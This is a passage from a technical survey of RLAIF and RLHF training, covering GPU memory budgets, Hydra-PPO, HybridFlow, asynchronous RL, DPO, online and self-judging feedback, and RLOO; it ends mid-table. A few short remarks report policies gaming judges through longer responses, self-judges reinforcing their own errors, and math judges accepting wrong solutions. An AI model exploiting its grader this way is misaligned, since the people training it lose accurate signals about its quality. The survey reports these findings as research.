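In canonical RLAIF, the labeler needs 140 GB and the RL stage needs 280 GB, but they can use the same GPUs at different times, so the pipeline's peak is 280 GB. Even a labeler with 140 billion weights wouldn't raise it. In direct RLAIF, a 70-billion-weight judge replaces the 14 GB reward model and has to be available in every round, which raises the total by 126 GB, or 45%.

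Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write that RLAIF reduces the cost of annotation but keeps the computational complexity of the usual pipeline with a policy and a critic. The number of bytes of memory used in the RL stage of canonical RLAIF is consistent with this.

### Working memory

These totals leave out the memory that models use while processing text. Part of it holds activations, the intermediate results that training keeps until it has computed the gradient. DeepSpeed's documentation page *Memory Requirements* warns that with long texts, this working memory can be as large as the weights, gradients and optimizer state combined.

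Generation also needs memory for a cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. For each token, Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, stores two lists of 4,096 numbers in each of its 32 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token. A prompt and response totaling 2,048 tokens therefore need about 1.1 GB, and 64 such pairs at once need about 69 GB, almost five times as much as the model's weights.

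A reward model scores a finished response in one pass, so it doesn't need a key-value cache, but a judge that writes out its reasoning does. NVIDIA's *Theoretical Memory Estimator* leaves out several smaller items, such as buffers for communication between GPUs, and NVIDIA advises users to check its estimates by measuring actual runs.

### One base model in four roles

At the start of RL, the policy is identical to the reference model, and in many systems the critic is identical to the reward model. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used this overlap to avoid storing the same weights twice.

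Their method depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a network's original weights and trains a small correction, called an adapter, alongside each weight matrix. For an input h and an original matrix W, the layer computes:

output = W h + B A h

Training changes only the thin matrices A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. At rank 128, the setting Santacroce and colleagues used, A and B together have about 1 million. Adapters of this rank on all the linear layers inside Llama 7B have about 320 million weights in total. At 18 bytes per weight, training them takes about 6 GB, compared with 126 GB for the full model.

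Leaving out the adapter's term, B A h, restores the original network exactly, so the system can get the reference model's probabilities by running the policy with its adapter switched off, and the reward model's score by running the critic without its adapter. Two base models then fill all four roles. In the paper's tests, this saved about 20% of the memory that LoRA training otherwise used, without reducing performance.

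Santacroce and colleagues then merged the two base models. They gave one network two output layers, one for token probabilities and one for a score, and trained both on the same comparisons. The loss was the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred response plus a preference loss, usually multiplied by 0.1. During RL, the network turns on one adapter to generate responses as the policy and another to predict values as the critic. With both adapters off, it supplies the reference probabilities and the reward. They call this method Hydra-PPO.

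They measured memory per GPU and time per response on Llama 7B, using a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs:

| Method | Base models | Adapter sets | Batch per GPU | Memory for models | Memory for activations | Total memory | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all weights trained (estimate) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 111.8 GB | 101.3 GB | 220 GB | Not measured |
| PPO with LoRA | 4 | 2 | 1 | 53.2 GB | 12.5 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 |
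| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 2 | 4 | 15.9 GB | 52.8 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 |
| Hydra-PPO with one shared adapter | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14.3 GB | 51.4 GB | 67.9 GB | 5.01 |

The memory used for models is close to the calculated size of their weights, which is 56 GB for four frozen 7-billion-weight models and 14 GB for one. Hydra-PPO uses no less memory in total than ordinary LoRA because the researchers used the memory it freed to process four responses at a time instead of one. This reduced the time per response by 65%. Almost all of the time saved was in generation and scoring, which took 4.88 seconds instead of 17.23, while the update took about 1.5 seconds with either method.

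The effect on quality is less clear. GPT-4 judged the finished policies on four datasets, and Hydra-PPO on Llama 7B had an average win rate of 55.5%, compared with 50.7% for PPO with LoRA. On a smaller model with 1.3 billion weights, tested on two of the datasets, PPO with LoRA did better, at 56.6% compared with 52.3% for Hydra-PPO. Santacroce and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may lack the capacity to combine the two jobs. They didn't train all the weights with PPO, because of the cost, so the results don't measure how much quality is lost by using LoRA.

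Sharing one adapter between the policy and the critic worked badly. With Llama 7B, the average win rate was 46.5%, lower than the 48.5% of the model before RL, and the researchers needed several attempts to find workable settings. On questions from Stack Exchange, the policy learned to repeat its answers. The researchers suspect that combining the policy and critic made PPO's usual instability worse. Stiennon and colleagues had separated the two networks in 2020 for a similar reason. Hydra-PPO shows that the policy and critic can share frozen weights as long as their trainable weights are separate.

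GPT-4 had ranked the responses in one of the four datasets. Training a reward model on those rankings and then running PPO is standard RLAIF, although the paper calls everything RLHF. The researchers kept the same models in memory as for the other datasets, and they describe training on this dataset as the most consistent and well-behaved of the four.

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, used a related design for models of 7 and 29 billion weights. They loaded only the SFT model and stored the policy, critic and reward model as separate adapters and output layers. They could train the reward model through an adapter because it did about as well as when they trained all its weights. This design avoids Hydra-PPO's joint training but needs one more small adapter.

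The policy, critic and reference model can also share a network's lower layers if those layers are frozen. Havrilla and colleagues tested this on a simple task, writing text with positive sentiment, and found that about half the layers could stay frozen without lowering the best reward. For larger models, freezing layers saved nearly half the memory.

Sharing weights saves less memory when the reward model is small. Hydra-PPO requires a reward model the same size as the policy, while InstructGPT's reward model was about one-thirtieth the size of its largest policy. In direct RLAIF, the frozen base can also serve as the judge only if the initial policy is the judge, and a larger judge needs its own weights.

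### Is PPO two or three times as expensive as fine-tuning?

Santacroce and colleagues state that PPO needs over 3 times the memory of supervised fine-tuning. By the byte count above, fine-tuning one 7-billion-weight model takes 126 GB and PPO takes 280 GB, only 2.2 times as much.

Part of the difference comes from how training uses several GPUs. In data parallelism, each GPU has a full copy of the model and handles part of the batch. The master weights and Adam averages don't have to be duplicated on every GPU, so the system can divide these 12 bytes per weight among them. With d GPUs, NVIDIA gives the memory use per GPU as 6 + 12/d bytes per weight. For eight GPUs, that is 7.5 bytes instead of 18.

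A frozen model has no optimizer state to divide, so it still costs 2 bytes per weight on every GPU. As trained models become cheaper, the two frozen ones make up more of the total:

| Setup for 7-billion-weight models | Bytes per trained weight | Fine-tuning, per GPU | PPO, per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing divided | 18 | 126 GB | 280 GB | 2.2 |
| Divided over 8 GPUs | 7.5 | 52.5 GB | 133 GB | 2.5 |
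| Divided over 8 GPUs, 16-bit gradients | 5.5 | 38.5 GB | 105 GB | 2.7 |

Santacroce and colleagues split the optimizer state across eight GPUs, and their estimate of 111.8 GB for the four models is close to the last row. Even with unlimited GPUs, this split can't by itself raise the ratio above 3. The rest presumably comes from working memory, which accounts for nearly half of their 220 GB estimate for full PPO. This can't be checked exactly because the paper's memory table has no row for fine-tuning. They also extrapolated the full PPO figure from a smaller model, because the real run didn't fit on their machine.

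Both ratios are therefore reasonable, since the 2.2 covers a single copy of each model's parameters and the figure above 3 covers the memory a particular machine would need while running.

### Sharing GPUs or separating them

Four models can all share one set of GPUs, each have their own, or be split into groups that share. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) count 15 such arrangements in *HybridFlow*, and their software, now also known as verl, can use any of them.

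When models share GPUs, they run one at a time. This keeps the GPUs busy, but every GPU needs enough memory for its part of all four models. When models have separate GPUs, the three scoring models can run at the same time, and the policy and critic can train in parallel. But while the policy generates, the other three models' GPUs are idle.

Which arrangement is faster depends on the number of GPUs. Sheng and colleagues compared placements for PPO on up to 128 GPUs:

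| GPUs | Model sizes | Fastest placement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 64 | All sizes tested | All four models share |
| 96 | All four at 13 billion | Policy and reference model on one half, critic and reward model on the other |
| 96 to 128 | All four at 34 billion | The same two halves |
| 128 | All four at 13 billion | Separate: 64 for the policy, 32 for the critic, 16 each for the other two |
| 128 | Policy and reference model at 13 billion, critic and reward model at 70 billion | Critic alone on 64, the other three on 64 |

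Sharing GPUs between models loses its advantage on large clusters because the batch stays the same size, so each GPU gets fewer responses and spends more time communicating. Separating the models spreads each one over fewer GPUs. In the row with a 70-billion-weight critic, the system gives half the cluster to the critic because the critic is much larger than the policy and also has to be trained.

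When models share GPUs that don't have room for everything, the system can offload data a model isn't using to the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower, and copy it back when needed. According to DeepSpeed, offloading the optimizer state can reduce what stays on the GPU to 2 bytes per weight, so the weights of an 11-billion-weight model need only 22 GB. The system could also keep a reference model in ordinary memory between uses. Moving a model back and forth takes time in every round. An offloaded model is still part of the RL stage, even though it isn't always on a GPU.

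### A second copy of the policy for generation

The policy has to both generate responses and train on them. In training, the GPU can process all the tokens of a response at once because the response is already complete. Generation goes one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, and the GPU has to read all the weights again at every step. A 7-billion-weight model has 14 GB of weights, and an 80 GB A100 GPU can read about 2,000 GB per second. Each step therefore takes at least 7 milliseconds, and 256 tokens take at least 1.8 seconds, though the GPU does little arithmetic during that time.

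In DeepSpeed-Chat's benchmark, generating responses was only about 20% of the computation but could take much of the running time. Havrilla and colleagues report that generation could take up to 10 times as long as the forward and backward passes combined.

The best way to divide a model among GPUs also differs between training and generation. A 7-billion-weight policy might be split into eight parts for training on eight GPUs, but generation can be faster with four copies, each split over two GPUs. Generation time fell by 60% when Sheng and colleagues used two-way instead of eight-way splits for generation.

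Some systems therefore keep a second copy of the policy in software built for fast generation. This copy never computes a gradient and needs only 2 bytes per weight, so it adds 14 GB to the 7-billion-weight run. It takes as much memory as another reference model, but its weights have to change with the policy's, or it would keep generating responses with the old weights. After an update, the training side gathers the pieces of the new weights from its GPUs, rearranges them into the layout used for generation and sends them to the generation copy.

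For a policy with 70 billion weights, the system has to move 140 GB in every round. Sheng and colleagues cite a case in which the transfer took up to 36.4% of the round when training and generation ran on different GPUs. Their own design runs both tasks on the same GPUs and lays out the weights for each task so that every GPU can reuse the part it already has. This shortened the switch between training and generation by 55% on average and by up to 89%, or 78 seconds, for 70-billion-weight models.

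With better layouts and placements, *HybridFlow* processed 1.53 to 20.57 times as many tokens per second as earlier systems. The highest figure is against NeMo-Aligner, which had no generation cache at the time and spent up to 81% of each round generating. On PPO, *HybridFlow* averaged 3.67 times the throughput of DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times that of OpenRLHF, which gives each model its own GPUs. All the systems ran the same algorithms, so these gains come only from where and how the software runs the models.

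### Collecting and updating at the same time

The tests in *HybridFlow* fixed every response at 1,024 tokens. Real responses vary in length, and a synchronous system, which alternates between collecting responses and training on them, can't start an update until the longest response is complete. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most large-scale RL for language models is still synchronous, although a few very long responses can leave many processors idle.

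An asynchronous system generates new responses while it trains on earlier ones. Suppose one group of GPUs needs 60 seconds to generate and score a batch, and another needs 40 seconds to train on it. If they take turns, each round takes 100 seconds. If they work at the same time, a new batch is ready every 60 seconds, but it comes from an older version of the policy than the one being trained.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, tested how much of this staleness a training run can tolerate. Their asynchronous run trained Llama 3.1 8B on an instruction-following task 40% faster than a synchronous run and matched its final performance. Online DPO, which learns directly from comparisons of the policy's responses, was the most robust to old data of the algorithms they tested. Larger policies also tolerated old data better than smaller ones. Trying to save still more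 computation reduced performance.

PPO's ratio to the old policy already partly corrects for old data. An asynchronous batch may mix responses from several versions of the policy, so the system has to use the probabilities stored from the version that generated each response.

It also needs a limit on their age. *DORA* (2026) numbers the versions of the policy and sets a maximum lag K:

current version − version that wrote the response ≤ K

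When K is 2, a policy at version 10 can learn from responses written by versions 8, 9 and 10. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) controls this lag by changing how often it sends new weights to the generation machines. It reports that sending weights every one to four training steps kept training stable for algorithms that assume fresh data.

A long response may be generated by several versions of the model. *LlamaRL* (2025) interrupts long responses, saves the unfinished text and continues it in a later round, so one slow response doesn't delay the others. Its training and generation groups run in parallel and communicate at the end of each training step. The paper reports that, with corrections for old data, quality differed negligibly from that of fully synchronous training.

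That finding doesn't hold for every amount of delay. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when responses are very old, a few of them dominate each update. This happens because the correction weights each response by the product of its token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the response gets a weight of about 21,000. PPO avoids such extreme values by treating tokens separately and clipping their ratios, but this makes the correction only approximate.

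Huang and colleagues could predict the problem from the effective sample size, a standard measure of how many equally weighted responses a batch is worth:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 64 responses all have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 64. If one of them has a weight of 50, it drops to about 5, even though the system still had to generate all 64. Their method takes smaller training steps when the effective sample size falls, and uses a baseline that is designed for old data and doesn't require a critic. On mathematics and general reasoning tasks, it kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

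*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids training on old data. Its generation side queues each response as it finishes, and the training side starts processing it while others are still in progress. The generation copy gets new weights only after the whole batch is complete, so one version of the policy writes every response in it. This removes the need for a correction, but the system still has to wait for the last response before starting the next batch.

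None of these methods depends on whether people or a language model labeled the comparisons, because in canonical RLAIF the reward model has already been trained on those labels. In direct RLAIF, a judge scores responses during training, so its speed affects the schedule. If the judge takes 30 seconds to score a batch, collection takes 30 seconds longer unless the system scores some responses while it generates others. Overlapping collection with the update can also hide the delay, but the policy then learns from responses generated by an earlier version of itself.

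The judge also doesn't have to run on the training cluster. *HybridFlow* can call a reward program, such as a sandbox that tests code, as a remote function. A team could connect a judge in the same way. If the 70-billion-weight judge ran on other machines, the 7-billion-weight run would need 266 GB for the policy, critic and reference model, 14 GB less than with a local reward model.

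## 2023 and 2024: AI preferences without a reward model

Shared weights and better placement let PPO's four models run with fewer resources. Using fewer models also saves memory. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, critic or RL loop.

### How the reward becomes a log-ratio

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, now written with an equals sign:

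π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × e^(r / β) over every possible response to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so the formula is hard to use directly. But Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

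The last term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so this term cancels, just as adding 10 to both scores of a reward model changes nothing. Replacing π_best with π, the policy in training, turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

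Each response's score is now β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, since training began, the log-probability of the preferred response has risen from −42 to −40, while that of the rejected response has fallen from −36 to −37. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a difference of 0.3, and the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start, when the policy and the reference model were identical. The rejected response is still more probable, but the loss depends only on how much each log-probability has changed. It would also be 0.55 if the preferred response's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected response's by 4, so DPO can reduce its loss while making both responses less probable.

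The gradient raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the other's, both scaled by β × σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). The σ term is 0.5 at the start and about 0.43 in the example, and it approaches 0 when the preferred response's implicit reward is already much higher than the other's. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the language model could degenerate.

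They also proved that, under mild assumptions, a log-ratio of this kind can represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. DPO therefore has the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty. In practice, PPO trains on responses the policy has just generated, while DPO trains on those in the dataset. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

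### Two models, or one

A DPO step needs the log-probabilities that the policy being trained and the frozen reference model each assign to both responses. If each model has 7 billion weights, then not counting working memory, the two take up 140 GB, half as much as PPO with four models of that size.

Training can also run with only the policy in memory, without the reference model. The reference model's weights and the dataset are fixed, so its log-probabilities for a given pair are the same in every pass. A team can run it over the dataset once and store the two log-probabilities for each pair before training starts. PPO doesn't allow this because the policy generates new responses in every round. The reference model still affects the outcome through the stored values, because it builds the KL constraint into the loss, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

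DPO doesn't reward a model for responses it writes during training, so many people wouldn't call it RL. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) still calls DPO on AI labels "RLAIF", because DPO optimizes the same objective as RL with a reward model and takes the same kind of comparisons as input. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the name only for the version with a reward model and RL. "Trained with RLAIF" can therefore mean that the last stage used four models or one.

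DPO also allows the labeler to run either before training or at every training step, and the labeler can be an earlier version of the policy.

### Offline: GPT-4 labels a dataset

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of AI preferences. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models answer each one, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from the small Pythia-12B to GPT-4. GPT-4 then rated the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score. They showed it all four responses to a prompt at once to keep its standards consistent.

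The dataset can be used with more than one method. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight reward model on it and then ran PPO, as in canonical RLAIF. A version of the reward model trained only on the GPT-4 scores agreed with human choices in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labeled datasets. Adding human comparisons from other public datasets to the training data raised this to 71.0%.

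*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used the same scores for DPO. The team, at the AI company Hugging Face, first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they then paired the response with the highest average score, as preferred, with a random one of the other three, as rejected. The fine-tuned model was both the initial policy and the reference. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

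GPT-4 had finished labeling the responses before training began. As a commercial model, it ran on OpenAI's machines and never used memory on Hugging Face's. The models that wrote the responses weren't needed during training either.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6% of the time and the Llama model won 92.7%. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it is known to favor models trained on its output.

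A separate test with shorter training shows how much each step contributed:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with no fine-tuning first | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Then fine-tuning on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Instead, DPO on UltraFeedback pairs | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO's gain on AlpacaEval is 0.4 points, well within the uncertainty of about 1.2 points that Tunstall and colleagues report for each score. They nevertheless describe the gain as large on both benchmarks.

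### Online: a judge at every training step

None of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses was Zephyr's own policy. Even pairs that the initial policy writes become stale as training changes it. Guo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, dealt with this by moving the labeling into the training loop. At each step:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A judge compares them in both orders, and the software averages the results.
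3. The policy takes one DPO step on that pair.

The gradient treats the judge's choice as a fixed label and doesn't pass through the judge or the sampling. The judge and the reference model must both be available throughout training, the latter because its log-probabilities for new responses can't be computed in advance. Online DPO therefore uses a policy, a reference model and a judge. Direct RLAIF uses these three models plus a critic.

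Calling the judge so often takes a lot of compute. Guo and colleagues saw changes in behavior after about 2,000 steps of 128 prompts each. This required about 256,000 comparisons, or 512,000 runs of the judge, because it evaluates every pair twice.

Their policy was PaLM 2 XS and their judge PaLM 2 L, the sizes that Lee and colleagues had used for canonical RLAIF. Human raters compared the best online policy with the best offline one:

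| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

These figures overstate the value of fresh data because the runs differed in the source of the feedback as well as its timing. The offline runs learned from human labels on older responses, while the online runs learned from a large model's labels on new ones. The training curves are better evidence of the effect of timing. In evaluations by Gemini Pro, another Google model, the offline policy's summaries deteriorated sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online policy's kept improving.

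Guo and colleagues also had raters choose among summaries from four policies. The raters preferred online DPO's summaries 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and canonical RLAIF's 3%, with ties in the remaining 26%. The RLAIF run used the same large labeler as online DPO, so a better labeler can't explain the gap between those two.

To explain the advantage over RLAIF, the researchers ran online DPO again with the RLAIF run's frozen reward model choosing the preferred responses. This policy did better than canonical RLAIF, but it won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on the judge's choices. Most of the advantage thus seems to come from using the language model's labels directly instead of a reward model trained on its past labels.

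Length accounts for some of the preference, since the online policy wrote significantly longer summaries, but its summaries still had the highest ratings within each group when Guo and colleagues grouped them by length. They could also control length by changing the judge's instructions, whereas canonical RLAIF would need new labels and a new reward model. When they told the judge to prefer answers that were helpful and "very short", the average length on helpful dialogue fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, just above the SFT model's 3.19.

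### Self-judging: one set of weights writes and scores

Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University removed the separate labeler in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They wanted a judge that could improve along with the policy, since a frozen reward model can't improve during training. They trained three successive versions of the model, starting from Llama 2 70B.

The first model, M1, came from supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A fine-tuned Llama model had written the example grades, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. M1 then wrote four responses to each of a set of new prompts and graded each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The average of the three grades was the response's score. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair, unless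 their scores tied. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then wrote and graded responses in the same way, and DPO on 6,942 new pairs produced M3.

The judge is always the model produced by the previous iteration, and its weights stay fixed while it grades. M1 grades its own responses, and those grades are then used to train M2. Writing and grading therefore require only one set of weights. DPO trains the policy using a frozen reference model or that model's stored log-probabilities. *AIPO* (2024), which describes a similar iterative method with a separate reward model, also replaces the reference model at each iteration.

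| | Offline | Online | Self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the responses | Other models | Current policy | Latest finished version of the policy |
| Who labels them | Separate labeler | Separate judge | The same version that wrote them |
| When | Once, before training | At every step | Between DPO runs |
| Models needed during DPO | Policy and reference | Policy, reference and judge | Policy and reference |
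| Reference log-probabilities computable in advance | Yes | No | Yes, for each run |

Training still used other models, with a fixed Llama 2-Chat 70B writing the new prompts and Anthropic's Claude 2 comparing checkpoints to determine when to stop each run.

GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 256 test prompts. M2 beat M1 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, with the rest ties. M3 beat M2 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, the win rate rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. The researchers' own blind ratings on 50 prompts also favored the later versions.

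The models also got better at grading. M1 agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of answer pairs, M2 on 80.4% and M3 on 81.7%, although neither DPO run included new grading examples. The grading examples used for M1 made a much larger difference, since the same base model without them reached only 65.1%.

Part of the measured progress may come from longer responses, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, since M3's average response was more than twice as long as M1's. *AIPO* reports the same growth with a separate reward model, so self-judging isn't necessarily the cause. Its explanation is that responses from the same policy are so similar that the scorer can't rank them accurately, and DPO then rewards superficial differences. Yuan and colleagues also found smaller gains in mathematics and reasoning, and concluded that their method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge better.

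Later work changed how the pairs are made or scored. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) takes the preferred and rejected responses from different versions of the model, past and future. Wu and colleagues add a "meta-judge".

### Does the gain come from a stronger labeler?

Zephyr was fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's dialogues and then trained on GPT-4's preferences. Sharma and colleagues, at Stanford University and Toyota Research Institute, suspected that this common arrangement makes AI feedback look more valuable than it is. The preference stage might only make up for weak example answers, in which case a team could fine-tune on GPT-4's answers instead.

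They tested this on several open base models, including Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek, using about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each model went through three kinds of training:

| Training | Example answers | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | GPT-3.5, all prompts | None |
| RLAIF (with DPO) | GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% |
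| Fine-tuning on the labeler's answers | GPT-4, all prompts | None |

The 10% share hardly disadvantaged RLAIF, because fine-tuning on ten times as many prompts improved a Llama 7B model only slightly. Sharma and colleagues also gave RLAIF two advantages. One response in each pair came from the model that had written the example answers, which worked better than taking both from the policy. The model that labeled the training pairs also graded the final test, using the same instructions.

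RLAIF beat ordinary fine-tuning, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points on AlpacaEval, with Llama 7B the main exception. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

The researchers explained this with a simulation that had 100 possible responses. A strong teacher's responses clustered around the 80th percentile of quality and a weak student's around the 40th. Even with 500,000 perfectly labeled pairs of the student's responses, preference training left the student much worse than a model that simply imitated the teacher. The student rarely produced a very good response, so the training had few to reinforce.

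In *Zephyr*, fine-tuning on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses made the model worse, which seems to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' result. But each of those responses was the best of four from models picked at random from a pool of 17, so GPT-4 had answered only about 24% of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned on responses from one strong model throughout.

If a stronger labeler were the whole explanation, a model couldn't improve by learning from a judge no better than itself. Lee and colleagues' same-checkpoint experiment is evidence against that, because the direct RLAIF policy improved on the model it started from, which was also its judge. Guo and colleagues varied the judge's size while keeping the policy at PaLM 2 XS. Gemini Pro then compared the summaries:

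| Judge | Win rate against SFT model | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| PaLM 2 S | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95% | 82% | 87% |

A judge the same size as the policy was enough for a large improvement over the SFT model, and even a smaller judge helped. On helpful dialogue, a PaLM 2 S policy trained with the smaller PaLM 2 XS as judge beat its SFT model 77% of the time, compared with 92% when PaLM 2 L was the judge.

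So AI feedback can improve a model without a stronger labeler, but the improvement is much larger with one. The Google experiments don't refute the narrower claim by Sharma and colleagues, because none of them included a policy fine-tuned on the large model's own answers, which might have outperformed all the policies they tested.

The remaining disagreement is whether judging a response is easier than writing one. Guo and colleagues argue that it is, which would explain how a model can learn from a judge of equal or lower ability. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that language models are often better at producing answers than at telling good ones from bad. They add that judging can also take more compute, since the judge has to read the prompt and both responses. They think people find comparing responses much easier than writing them, so they don't extend their conclusion to RLHF.

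Imitation is the sensible first step for a team with access to a much better model, but the results with judges of equal strength are more relevant to other teams.

### When judge and policy make the same mistakes

A model that judges its own responses may grade its own errors as correct. If it has learned a false claim and repeats it in all four responses to a prompt, the grades depend on style and completeness, and training doesn't correct the error. If only three responses contain the error and the model gives the correct one a lower grade, DPO makes the error more common. Yuan and colleagues graded each response three times, but repeated grading doesn't correct a false claim the model has learned.

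*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simplified form of self-judging in which the reward is the policy's own log-probability for the response:

r_t(x, y) = log π_t(y | x)

If the policy gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.3, their rewards are about −0.5 and −1.2, so training favors the wrong one. With the probabilities reversed, the same rule makes the policy more reliable, which may be why the method can work at all. The paper cites 2025 experiments in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The method depends on whether the policy's preferred answer is usually right, which the reward doesn't measure.

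The accuracy figures for the Llama models don't settle how serious the problem is. Yuan and colleagues tested grading on answers written by people, so M3's 81.7% accuracy doesn't show how well it spots errors in its own responses. They ran only three iterations, did no safety evaluation, and left open whether reward hacking can occur. The math judges in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* accepted ordinary wrong solutions, the kind of error that a judge that shares the policy's misconceptions would be least likely to catch.

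In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the policy, which writes plans for alignment research experiments, and the model that scores them. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 reviews a limited number of plans, and its written comments guide Haiku's scoring. The researchers treat training on Haiku's unaided scores as the weak baseline and training directly on Opus's scores as the upper limit, which they consider too expensive for normal use. They measure how much of the gap between the two the comments close and how many reviews this takes.

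## 2024 to 2026: removing the critic and the reference model

DPO saves memory by leaving out the RL loop. Other researchers kept the loop but removed models from it, starting with the critic because a model in training takes so much memory. From 2025, some teams also dropped the reference model. Whether that is safe seems to depend on where the reward comes from.

### One reward at the end of a response

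In a game or a robotics task, rewards arrive along the way and chance events change the situation, so a critic helps by updating its prediction at every step. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model's response has neither feature. The reward model gives one score, after the last token, and the next situation is always the text so far plus the token just chosen.

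The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, therefore treat the whole response as one action. The policy picks a response and gets a reward, and the episode ends. The baseline only has to estimate one number per prompt, the policy's expected reward, and averaging actual rewards does this without another network.

Ahmadian and colleagues' second argument concerns noise. PPO was developed with policies that started from random weights, where one noisy update can do a lot of damage. An SFT model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each point, so they expected its updates to be much steadier. They tested this by varying λ, the GAE setting that controls how much the advantages rely on the critic's predictions. The policy's reward rose with λ across the values 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the critic matters least at 1. PPO's clip affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average,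 and removing both the clip and the ratio did no harm.

### RLOO: the other responses as the baseline

Ahmadian and colleagues tried two replacements for the critic. One was REINFORCE with the running average of all past rewards as its baseline. The other was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a method from 2019, in which the policy writes k responses to each prompt and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

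advantage_i = R(x, y_i) − average of R(x, y_j) over the other k − 1 responses

R includes the KL penalty for the whole response, so RLOO still needs a reference model. The baseline for each response excludes that response's reward, which keeps it independent of the response, so subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the gradient.

The researchers trained Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, two open models, on the Reddit summaries and Anthropic dialogues that earlier studies had used. GPT-4 then compared the policies' responses with the ones in the datasets. The table gives each method's win rate:

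| Method | Critic | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
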